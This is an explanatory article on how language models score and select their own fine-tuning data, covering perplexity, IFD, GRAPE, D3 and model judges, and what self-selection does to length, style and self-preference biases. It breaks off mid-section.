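# Letting a language model select its own fine-tuning data, and what this does to its biases

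## How a model comes to select its own training data

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, in a stage called pre-training. The model can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. So developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a far smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. People write some of these examples and other language models write many more, so there are usually more than a developer wants to use. Increasingly, a language model chooses which ones to use, and sometimes it is the same model that will learn from them.

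Most research on this choice concerns instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples that each pair an instruction with a response. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of selection methods, describes how the training works. Software splits each example into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in the instruction and then goes through the response token by token, each time giving a probability to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise those probabilities, counting only the response tokens. A fine-tuned model therefore drifts towards whatever its example responses have in common, which could be correct arithmetic or a habit of opening with a compliment.

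### Why developers leave examples out

The most obvious reason to train on a subset of the data is to save computation, which grows with the number of tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose fine-tuning set still held 871,000 examples and 7.23 billion tokens after filtering. The examples also vary in quality. Qin and colleagues mention wrong labels and responses that do not match their instructions. They also note that easy and near-identical examples crowd out rare ones, so selecting a good subset means thinning out common examples as well as removing bad ones.

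A surprising amount of the training data can be removed without making the model worse. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples written by an OpenAI model, and let a small model pick about 5% of them for its own training. Three people then compared its answers to 100 instructions with those of a model trained on the full set. The 5% model won 49 times, tied 25 times and lost 26 times. On a second dataset, WizardLM, a model trained on a tenth of the data won 37 times and lost 31 times, which is hardly a difference on 100 instructions.

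Later studies mostly agree that a selected subset can roughly match or beat the full data. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, found that 10% subsets beat the full data on most tests, but on school mathematics problems the full WizardLM set did better than every subset they tried. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) reports that subsets of 10,000 examples did better than the whole pool in 12 of 18 settings. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, nearly matched full-data performance with half the examples on three question-answering datasets, and random selection often did as well as selection by a model's scores.

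Some developers discard much less. For the reasoning examples used to train the open model Olmo 3, each phase of filtering removed at most 1% of the data from most sources (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The share removed matters a good deal for bias, because a filter that discards 1% of the examples can do little to skew the rest, while one that discards 95% can completely change the makeup of the set.

### The procedure

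Older filters used rules that people wrote, such as dropping duplicates, text in the wrong language, and anything below a minimum length. These rules don't account for what a particular model can already do. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from these rules to scores that a model produces.

1. Assemble a pool, the full set of candidate examples.
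2. Choose a scorer, the model whose probabilities or judgements will rank the pool. It may be the model in training, an earlier copy of it, or another model altogether.
3. Score every example.
4. Set a cut-off, such as the top tenth, everything above a certain mark, or a band in the middle.
5. Fine-tune on the examples that remain.
6. Stop there, or return to step 3 with the new model as scorer. Each pass is a round.

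The simplest rule for step 4 takes the highest-scoring examples until the budget runs out. Qin and colleagues also describe a softer rule, which draws examples at random with probability proportional to their scores. An example with a score of 2 then has a quarter of the chance of an example with a score of 8, whereas the simplest rule might never select it. If the scorer gives slightly higher scores to one kind of text, the simplest rule can exclude other kinds entirely.

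The scoring format also affects the selection. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models score 15,406 candidates in five formats. With a plain yes-or-no format, candidates tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts, so most selections were random. Fine-tuning on the selected data still beat fine-tuning on a random selection, and no format was detectably better than the others.

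Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vela*, describe a recent run of steps 1 to 5. They made a pool of 100,000 tasks from the anonymised records of 100,000 users of a social media platform. A typical task shows a model part of a person's history and asks what that person will buy or watch next. The model they meant to train, a version of Qwen with 35 billion parameters, attempted every task four times. A much larger Qwen model scored the attempts, and they kept the tasks on which the smaller model averaged between 0.2 and 0.8 out of 1. This removed tasks that were too hard for the smaller model and tasks it had already mastered. The larger model then wrote four solutions to each remaining task, and the best one went into the training set if its score beat the smaller model's average.

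About 75,000 examples remained after filtering, and training on them raised the small model's score from 51.5 to 63.0 on a test of similar tasks. The difficulty filter accounts for little of this gain. The model scored 62.4 whether its 37,500 training examples were filtered for difficulty or not, though the filter added about a point on average across four other tests of the same general kind.

Many projects score the data only once. Yang and colleagues note that an initially correct score becomes outdated as the model learns. Scoring again during training keeps the scores current but takes more computation.

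### What the scorer measures

Much of this depends on token probabilities. For example, a model might be given the instruction "Describe last night's weather in three words", with "Rain fell overnight" as the response and each word as one token. If the model, given the instruction, assigns a probability of 1/2 to "Rain", 1/4 to "fell" after "Rain", and 1/8 to "overnight" after "Rain fell", the probability of the whole response is the product of the three, 1/64.

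Products shrink as texts get longer, which would make every long response look improbable. Researchers therefore average over the tokens. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability (0.69, 1.39 and 2.08), average the three (1.39), and undo the logarithm by taking the exponential. The result is the perplexity, which here is 4:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p over the N response tokens )

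A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If we replace the single word "overnight" with "upwards", and the model gives "upwards" a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity rises to 20.

Low perplexity means that the text is predictable to the model. Perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text, so another model would give the same text a different value. *PPL-Factory* (2026) therefore treats perplexity as a measure of how difficult an example is for a given model, one that follows directly from the training loss. But perplexity may be high because the model lacks knowledge that the text contains, or because the text is wrong, such as a claim that rain falls upwards.

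Common signals include perplexity, difficulty scores and quality judgements. Perplexity measures how predictable an example is to the scorer. Difficulty scores estimate how hard the task is, either from the share of attempts that fail, as in *Vela*, or by comparing how well the scorer predicts the response with and without its instruction (instruction-following difficulty, or IFD). Quality judgements come from a judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare examples.

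The developers of the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. It rated each response on a five-point scale for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). Researchers have not agreed on what makes an example high-quality. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) complain in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* that the field uses the term widely but seldom defines it. If the prompt doesn't define quality either, the judge's ratings depend on its own tendencies.

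### Borrowed text, the model's own text, and two kinds of fault

In the LLM-jp-4 project, gpt-oss-120b had also written much of the material it graded. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the small model picked from a fixed pool that another model had written. A fixed pool written by people or other models can contain things that the model in training would never have produced. When the candidates are the model's own answers, selection mainly changes how often the model does what it already does some of the time. This can still be useful, because a model that solves a problem once in ten tries has a correct solution to learn from, provided that something picks it out.

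Xiao and colleagues tried both sources of answers. Training the small model on 9,375 of its own solutions raised its score by 2.0 points, to 53.5. Training it on about half as many solutions from the larger model raised its score by 7.7 points, to 59.2. The self-taught version showed no average gain on five general tests, and it lost 2.0 points on one of them, a set of hard science questions. These results suggest that a model may improve much less when it learns only from itself, but they do not isolate the effect of self-selection, since the larger model's solutions were presumably better as well as unfamiliar.

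The data a model needs also depends on what is wrong with the model. A gap is something the model cannot do or does not know but could learn from suitable data, such as Portuguese inheritance law. A bias is a systematic tilt in what the model produces or prefers, towards a style, a group, an opinion or an answer. A model that knows the law but explains it in six paragraphs when the user wanted one line has a bias. More examples about the law may close the gap, but they will not correct the bias if they all run to six paragraphs. To correct the bias, the developer has to change the mix of examples.

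Research on selection has concentrated on gaps. Qin and colleagues observe that most selection methods for instruction tuning ignore bias. They use the word in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean unfairness over such things as gender, race, religion and political ideology. They add that models tend to show more of this bias after instruction tuning than before.

There are respectable arguments both that selection by the model repairs its faults and that it deepens them. If the developer keeps the examples the model predicts badly, the training set fills up with material the model lacks, which counteracts its habits to some extent. Yang and colleagues describe a proposal to keep such high-perplexity examples to prevent model collapse, the loss of variety in models that train on model-written text. The theory is that collapse sets in when the model already predicts its training data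 well. Support for the proposal so far comes from simulations.

If the developer keeps what the model finds natural or rates as good, we should expect the opposite. Yang and colleagues also report that models can select outputs that agree with their own errors over correct ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a "self-confirming loop", in which the same model writes and evaluates the outputs, so its evaluations share the biases of its writing. Rewards that depend on the model's confidence then favour the mistakes it is most confident about.

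When a developer asks a model that writes long, formal answers to pick the better of two correct replies for its training data, it may well pick the longer one. For example, a user might ask whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One reply reads "Yes, for about a month, but cool it quickly first", and the other makes the same points in four paragraphs, with headings. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) gathers evidence that models often use more words than necessary even when told to be brief, and that GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. Choosing the longer reply would look like self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate text like its own above equally good text from elsewhere, but a general bias towards longer answers would produce the same result.

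The outcome is not certain. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges, most of them favoured longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Long responses are also not always padded. Necula and colleagues found that examples with long responses relative to their prompts were the most useful early in fine-tuning, but they warn that filtering on this ratio may undervalue short answers that are correct and useful. A developer who filters for length may therefore have sound evidence for doing so and still train the model to be wordy.

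The developer could instead drop the judge and keep whichever reply has the higher perplexity. For a long-winded model, that may well be the blunt reply, in which case training on it pushes the model toward bluntness. But this method would also keep a reply full of typing errors, or one that recommends leaving the rice on the counter overnight. And if the model wrote all the candidates itself, there may be no blunt reply for either method to select. If the new model then selects data again, the bias may grow with each round, which researchers call amplification.

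## Scoring examples by perplexity and difficulty

Keeping only the examples with the highest perplexity trains poor models in practice, even though these examples might seem to show what a model has yet to learn. *D3* (2025), which introduces a selection method of the same name, tests this rule on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. A judge compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole pool. The winning score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts, plus 1, so a score of 1 means a draw. The model trained on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest perplexity scored 0.19, while one trained on a random 5% scored 0.97. Li and colleagues found much the same in 2023, when models trained on the highest-perplexity part of Alpaca fell well short of one trained on all of it.

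High perplexity can have causes other than missing knowledge and errors. A response may include something nobody could guess, such as a phone number. The instruction may also allow many good answers. A story about a lighthouse can begin in thousands of ways, so the model will give each one a low probability. Perplexity combines all of these causes into one number, so ranking by perplexity puts both useful new examples and noisy ones at the top.

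In *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024) examined the hardest examples in a similar ranking. They measured what share of the total fall in an example's perplexity came in the first pass of training, and ranked the examples with the smallest share as the hardest. They read 250 examples from the hardest 1% of Alpaca and found that six (2.4%) were noise. One pairs a request for a "feature vector" of a sentence with a meaningless row of ones and zeros. By comparison, a human clean-up of the whole dataset had removed 0.47% of examples.

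Six is a small number, and nearly all of the hardest examples were sound, so noise may be only part of the problem. The hardest examples may also resemble one another. The D3 method combines difficulty with a measure of variety, and its winning score on Alpaca fell from 1.27 to 0.38 when that measure was removed.

### Measuring what the instruction adds

Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes by measuring how much the instruction helps. They reasoned that a pre-trained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and must mainly learn to follow instructions. Their instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score divides the difficulty of predicting a response with its instruction by the difficulty of predicting it without. A response full of rare words is hard to predict either way, so the division should remove some of the difficulty that comes from the wording itself. They first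 computed the score with LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023.

1. Sort the instructions into 100 clusters of similar meaning, take 10 from each, and train the model once through these 1,000 examples. This gives it a basic ability to follow instructions.
2. For each example in the pool, compute the loss of the response given the instruction. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.
3. Compute the loss of the same response with no instruction in front of it.
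4. Divide the loss with the instruction by the loss without it.
5. Discard every example that scores above 1.
6. Keep the highest-scoring examples that remain, up to 5% or 10% of the pool, and train on them.

The original score is therefore a ratio of losses. Later papers, including Han and Huang's and *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025), use the same name for a ratio of perplexities. The table below gives both ratios for three invented examples.

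| Response | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of a given sentence | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Short story | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Recipe attached to a question about tax | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 1.22 |

The translation ranks low because its instruction makes it much easier to predict, which suggests that the model can already follow that instruction. The story's instruction barely makes it easier to predict, so IFD selection keeps it. The recipe is harder to predict after the question about tax than it is alone. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the instruction and response are mismatched, so their method discards the recipe.

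Both versions discard the same examples, because each ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the instruction raises the loss. But they can rank the remaining examples differently. Suppose the instruction lowers the loss from 4.0 to 3.6 on a difficult text and from 1.0 to 0.8 on an easy one. The ratio of losses ranks the difficult text higher (0.90 against 0.80), while the ratio of perplexities ranks it lower (0.67 against 0.82). The 2023 version leans more towards text that is improbable in itself, and results for one version may not hold for the other.

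The cut-off at 1 is also better at catching responses that don't match the instruction than responses that are factually wrong. If the instruction asks for the largest planet and the response is "Saturn", the question still makes "Saturn" far more probable than it would be without the question, so the score stays below 1. If the model knows the right answer, "Saturn" will also score higher than "Jupiter", so the false example will rank above the true one.

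The method still worked in Li and colleagues' comparisons. Models trained on the examples with the lowest IFD scores did worse than those trained on any other selection they tried. The preliminary training helped but was not essential, since a model trained on a 10% subset chosen without it still beat one trained on the full Alpaca set. About 300 preliminary examples gave a clear improvement, and more added nothing.

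The evidence that the selected examples filled gaps in knowledge is weaker. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the model trained on 5% of Alpaca scored 36.5, compared with 41.7 for the model trained on the full set. Training on the WizardLM subset also lowered the score, as did training Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca subset, though the larger Llama 2 13B gained slightly. Newer models have not shown this loss. Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, and it scored 62.9 on MMLU with the 5% selected by IFD and 59.8 with the full set.

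Li and colleagues also found that the most common requests in the top 5% of their Alpaca ranking were "write story" and "generate story", while those in the bottom 5% were "rewrite sentence" and "edit sentence". They concluded that IFD finds tasks that need creativity and deep understanding. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction for an editing task, such as fixing the commas in a sentence, already contains almost the whole response, which makes the response much easier to predict. In a long story, the earlier sentences soon help predict the later ones more than the instruction does, so the score drifts towards 1 regardless of the story's quality.

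If that is right, picking long responses should work nearly as well as IFD, and in Fu and colleagues' experiments it did. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46.8 over eight tests when trained on the longest 5% of responses in Alpaca-GPT4, and 46.9 with IFD. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 56.9 with the longest responses and 56.8 with IFD. A developer who uses IFD may therefore be selecting partly for length.

### Keeping the response that fits the model

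*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) seems to recommend the opposite. Its method, GRAPE, starts from a pool with several responses to each instruction, written by different models. The model to be trained computes the probability of each response given the instruction, and the developer keeps the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, so responses unlike what the model would write can distort what it has already learned, and that closer responses disturb it less.

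The first experiment used about 80,800 instructions in coding, mathematics and logic. Six larger models wrote roughly ten extra responses to each, and the researchers filtered these by whether the final answer was right. They then trained four small models on different selections and averaged nine scores on coding and mathematics tests.

| Model trained | Original responses | Responses from Llama 3.1 405B | Three times as many responses | GRAPE |
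|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Training only on responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the models that wrote them, was never the best choice. Among responses that passed the check, how well they suited the model being trained mattered more than how strong the model that wrote them was.

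The second experiment took about 350,000 instructions, each with at least two different responses, from the existing data of two open projects, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 when fine-tuned on the most probable responses, 32.8 on random ones and 30.8 on the least probable. (The results table labels this last group "Highest", presumably for highest perplexity.) Fine-tuning on all 1.58 million available examples gave 33.2. Part of each average comes from a judge's ratings, and a judge that rates low-perplexity text higher could have widened the gap. But on competition mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, the most probable responses also beat random ones, 32.1 to 27.9.

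GRAPE's logic fails when taken to the limit. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those solutions, which should fit it very well. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 with them, against 36.8 with the original data, and the two other models tested this way also got worse. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety among the solutions. They had also cited the reinforcement of bias as a reason not to draw responses from the model itself.

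### Why both can work, and what each one favours

IFD compares examples with different instructions and picks the tasks that the model handles badly. GRAPE compares responses to the same instruction and picks the one whose wording and steps are most probable under the model. Given a pool with one instruction to correct the commas in a sentence and another to explain to a child why the moon changes shape, IFD would probably drop the first and keep the second. GRAPE would keep both and choose among several explanations of the moon's changing shape. A developer could use GRAPE to choose the responses and then IFD to choose the tasks.

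The two scores conflict if a developer uses both to make the same choice. Among several explanations of the moon that are equally predictable on their own, GRAPE would reject the one with the highest IFD score first. IFD's success across tasks is therefore no reason to prefer improbable responses within a task.

These scores also affect bias in different ways. IFD shifts the mix of tasks towards long, open-ended writing and away from editing, classifying and translating. It does not especially favor the model's own style, since the responses come from whoever wrote the pool. Training on the selected examples may make both terse and long-winded models wordier.

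GRAPE keeps the mix of instructions the same but changes which responses the model is trained on. For each instruction, it selects the response to which the model assigns the highest probability. That response could reflect the model's usual layout, method of solving equations or political opinions. Suppose each question about rent control has one response in favour and one against, and the model always assigns a slightly higher probability to the one in favour. GRAPE will then select only responses in favour, whereas a random draw weighted by probability would keep some of those against. The formula in the paper also has no correction for length, so taken literally it would favour short responses.

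It is still uncertain whether GRAPE makes models more biased in practice, because Zhang and colleagues mostly tested ability. They did run TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores might have fallen if choosing probable responses entrenched false beliefs, but all three models scored between 1 and 2 points higher than with random responses. This is mildly reassuring about misconceptions, but it provides little evidence about opinions or style, where no answer key can reveal a bias.

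### Refining the difficulty score

Later researchers reduced the computation IFD requires by scoring examples with a smaller model. *Superfiltering* (2024) uses GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose data for models many times its size. Mekala and colleagues got a similar result with their own score. A model with 350 million parameters chose data for one with 13 billion, whose win rate was about 1.4 points lower than when it chose its own data. The two models put about three in four pairs of Alpaca examples in the same order, and agreement rose as the scoring model got bigger.

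This is convenient for developers, but it weakens the idea that the method finds a particular model's gaps. If a small, older model can select examples nearly as well, much of the difficulty must come from the text itself, for example from its length or how open-ended the task is. The remaining differences between models' scores could reflect what each model lacks, or just noise.

Fu and colleagues examined the IFD score token by token, comparing each token's log-probability with and without the instruction. With GPT-2 as scorer, the instruction made almost no difference to 22% of the response tokens in Alpaca-GPT4. For example, once a response has mentioned a famous scientist and then "Albert", the next token is easy to guess whatever the instruction was. IFD gives these tokens the same weight as any other. T-SHIRT, the method Fu and colleagues propose, uses only the half or three-quarters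 of tokens on which the instruction has the largest effect.

T-SHIRT also reports that IFD scores are sensitive to small changes in wording. In one example, the instruction asks for the average of four numbers, and replacing "average" with "mean" made the score drop sharply. T-SHIRT therefore adds slight random noise to the numerical representation of each example, scores it 30 times, and favours examples whose scores stay high and steady. Despite this sensitivity, the gain over IFD was under a point on average for both models, at 47.7 against 46.9 for Llama 3.1 8B.

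The D3 method accounts for the many valid ways to answer by using entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A token can have a probability of 1% when the model gives equal probability to a hundred continuations, as it might for a character's name, or when it puts 99% on a single different token. The loss is 4.6 in both cases, but the entropy is 4.6 in the first and 0.06 in the second. D3 multiplies a rescaled loss by a factor that shrinks as entropy grows. In the simplest version of the formula, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the factor is 0.56 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

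A score like this should be good at finding examples that go against a model's habits. If a model almost always opens with a compliment, a response that goes straight to the answer scores highly because the model confidently predicted something else. But factual errors, such as naming Lyon as the capital of France, also score highly, so D3 has a second, larger model rate whether each example is reliable. Without those ratings, its winning score on Alpaca fell from 1.27 to 1.12.

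D3 beat IFD on all three public datasets, by about 0.1 each time. The gap was much larger on 64,881 examples from Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping platform, where the task was to write sales scripts for live broadcasts. D3 scored 1.11 overall and IFD 0.71, which was lower than random selection. Many different scripts can suit the same product, so the instruction may have done little to help the scoring model predict the one in the dataset.

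Han and Huang scored each example by how much it helps with other tasks, rather than by its own difficulty. Without any training, they placed each candidate before related tasks as a demonstration and measured how far it lowered those tasks' instruction-following difficulty (IFD) scores. The final score gives more weight to improvements on less similar tasks, and another rule excludes near-duplicates.

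Ranking by a simpler, unweighted version of this score selected very different examples from IFD. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 10% of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14% on WizardLM, where two unrelated rankings would share about 10%. Over the full rankings, the correlations are positive, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the abstract reports that difficulty and helpfulness are negatively correlated. The full method and IFD still produced models of similar quality. For Llama 3.1 8B, their winning scores were 1.22 and 1.20 on Alpaca-GPT4, and 1.17 and 1.19 on WizardLM, so difficult examples are apparently not the only useful ones.

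### Facts the model does not know

Difficulty scores could still help fill gaps in a model's knowledge if fine-tuning taught it new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question many times, preceded by one of ten sets of sample questions, and grouped the facts by how often the model answered correctly. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group and tested the copies on other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through the data.

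| Facts in the training set | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known: the model's top answer is always right | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known: the top answer is sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known: right only when the model samples less likely answers | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown: never right | 37.5 | 25.8 |

The most useful training facts were those the model partly knew. *Vela* similarly keeps tasks on which the model succeeds some of the time. Training on unknown facts did the most damage. After 50 passes on them, the model correctly answered only 56% of the test questions about facts it had known firmly.

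Gekhman and colleagues studied how this happens by training a model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped before it had learned them. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. Accuracy fell even on kinds of question not in the training set, so they suspected that the model was learning to give answers without any basis in what it knew. They tested only one model, and only on short answers.

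In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models and found a different main cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell about 15 points from its peak. This drop did not occur when the training set contained only known facts.

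To find out why, they invented places and assigned them to countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. A million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. New facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. If the model were just learning to make things up, the codes should have done similar harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

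Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of this damage by penalizing the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, a technique called self-distillation. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and the loss on old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. On 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, the penalty cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. Hard examples can therefore teach a model facts it lacks, if the developer trains for long enough and protects what the model already knows. But the penalty would presumably preserve the model's biases too.

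Other researchers avoid training on unfamiliar facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote training responses to include only claims that the base model could recall consistently. This reduced factual errors in two small models and largely preserved their general abilities. *PRISM* (2026) describes an earlier method, NOVA, that filters instruction data by how familiar it is to the model. Such methods make the model more reliable but don't fill the gaps in its knowledge.

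IFD tends to do the reverse on short factual questions, giving higher scores to those the model can't answer. This is because the question makes the response much easier to predict when the model knows the answer, which lowers the score. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring examples will therefore favour the facts that Gekhman and colleagues found most harmful, although stories and essays may outrank both kinds of question in a mixed pool.

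Hard examples can also teach a model to answer "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for those facts with that phrase. After training, the model answered only 59% of the test questions but got 62% of those right. When trained on the real answers instead, it attempted every question and got 43% right. With the "I don't know" answers, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 62% after 50 passes through the training data.

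## Asking the model to judge the quality of examples

An easily predicted response can still be wrong or useless, so a developer who wants good responses may use a judge instead of perplexity or IFD. Using the model in training as the judge costs little, but the model's own preferences then influence what it learns.

### A model that curates its own data

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had Meta's LLaMA models build and filter their own training sets. The researchers started with 3,200 examples that people had written and ranked, plus about 502,000 passages from web pages. The passages could serve as responses, but a model had to write the instructions.

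1. Train a copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 examples in reverse, so that it writes an instruction to fit a given response.
2. Use this copy to write an instruction for every web passage. For a passage about diamond cuts, it wrote a request to list the most popular cuts of the Art Deco era.
3. Train another copy on the 3,200 examples in the normal direction. This is the seed model.
4. Ask the seed model to rate every pair of instruction and passage on a five-point scale.
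5. Train a new model on the 3,200 examples and the top-rated pairs.
6. Have the new model rate the whole pool again, and train the final model on its top-rated pairs.

The strictest cut-off, a score of at least 4.5, kept 41,821 pairs, or about 8% of the pool. To see whether the ratings mattered, the researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on unrated pairs. Adding more unrated pairs did not improve the model's answers, while adding more top-rated pairs kept improving them. Training on the top-rated pairs alone worked no better than training on the human examples alone, but training on both together worked much better than training on the human examples alone.

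The seed model was nevertheless a poor judge. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs and judged a fifth of them good. The seed model gave its top rating to about ten pairs, of which four or five (44%) were good, so it found only 9% of the good pairs. The retrained model found 44% of them, largely because it gave the top rating about four times as often, and 52% of its picks were good. GPT-4 found 92% of the good pairs, and 88% of its picks were good.

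Even the pairs the seed model picked were more than twice as likely to be good as a random pair, which may be why such weak judging helped. The benefit of a better judge is less clear, because models trained on 100 examples from each judge had win rates of 35.7%, 37.7% and 41.0% against an older OpenAI model, each with a standard error of about three points.

Selecting the top-rated examples also made the data more like the seed set in at least one respect, the length of the instructions. Instructions averaged 352 characters in the whole pool, 115 in the top-rated part and 148 in the seed set. This is unsurprising, since the seed model had learned what a good pair looks like from the 3,200 seed examples. But the responses were passages written by people, so the model was not choosing among responses in its own style.

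### Training a separate scorer

A chatbot that rates examples one at a time tends to give most of them similar scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* by having ChatGPT compare versions of the same example. In their method, DEITA, ChatGPT rewrites a response five times, trying to make it more helpful, deeper or more detailed, then ranks and scores all six versions together. The researchers did this for 2,000 Alpaca examples and trained a small LLaMA model to predict the scores. They trained a complexity scorer in the same way, on instructions that ChatGPT had made progressively harder.

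They then selected 6,000 examples from each of two pools, one of strong datasets and one of weaker, more repetitive ones. The table shows how models trained on these selections scored on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| How the examples were chosen | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's direct quality ratings, 50,000 candidates | 5.61 | 4.44 |
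| Trained quality scorer, 50,000 candidates | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained quality scorer, full pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

ChatGPT's direct ratings did worse than random selection in both pools. The trained scorer did better, but in the stronger pool it needed all 300,000 candidates to beat random selection by more than 0.01 points. The complexity scorer followed a similar pattern, reaching 6.27 with the full stronger pool but only 5.73, below random selection, with 50,000 candidates.

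In the weaker pool, choosing the longest responses worked almost as well as using the quality scorer. The scorer may partly measure length, since ChatGPT was prompted to add detail in its rewrites. DEITA turns a judge's preferences into a score that takes little compute, but it doesn't remove any biases in those preferences.

### Separating self-preference from real quality

Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own kind of text, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of the answers' quality.

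Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared replies from two models. They defined the bias as a difference between two rates of agreement:

bias = P(judge agrees with people | people prefer the judge's reply) − P(judge agrees with people | people prefer the other reply)

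GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

But an unbiased judge can also score high on this measure if its own replies are usually better and people sometimes vote for the worse reply. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 90% of pairs, and people pick the worse reply 20% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with people in 97% of the pairs where they chose GPT-4's reply, but in only 31% of the pairs where they chose the other reply, because most of those votes would be mistakes. The measured bias would be 0.67. People preferred GPT-4's reply in about 88% of the pairs the researchers counted, so a good part of the 0.52 may not be bias.

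*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's verdicts with those of three other strong models, whose combined verdicts matched human raters on 74 of 100 comparisons. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The three outside models gave it 54.5%, so Qwen if anything underrated its own answers. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so a comparison with Llama's verdicts alone would have made Qwen look biased towards itself. Smaller Qwen models often did show a large bias, which reached 41.7 points for the smallest, though it was only 2.1 points for one with 14 billion parameters.

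Another way is to keep the answers the same and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families of open models. For each of 194 prompts, judges from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

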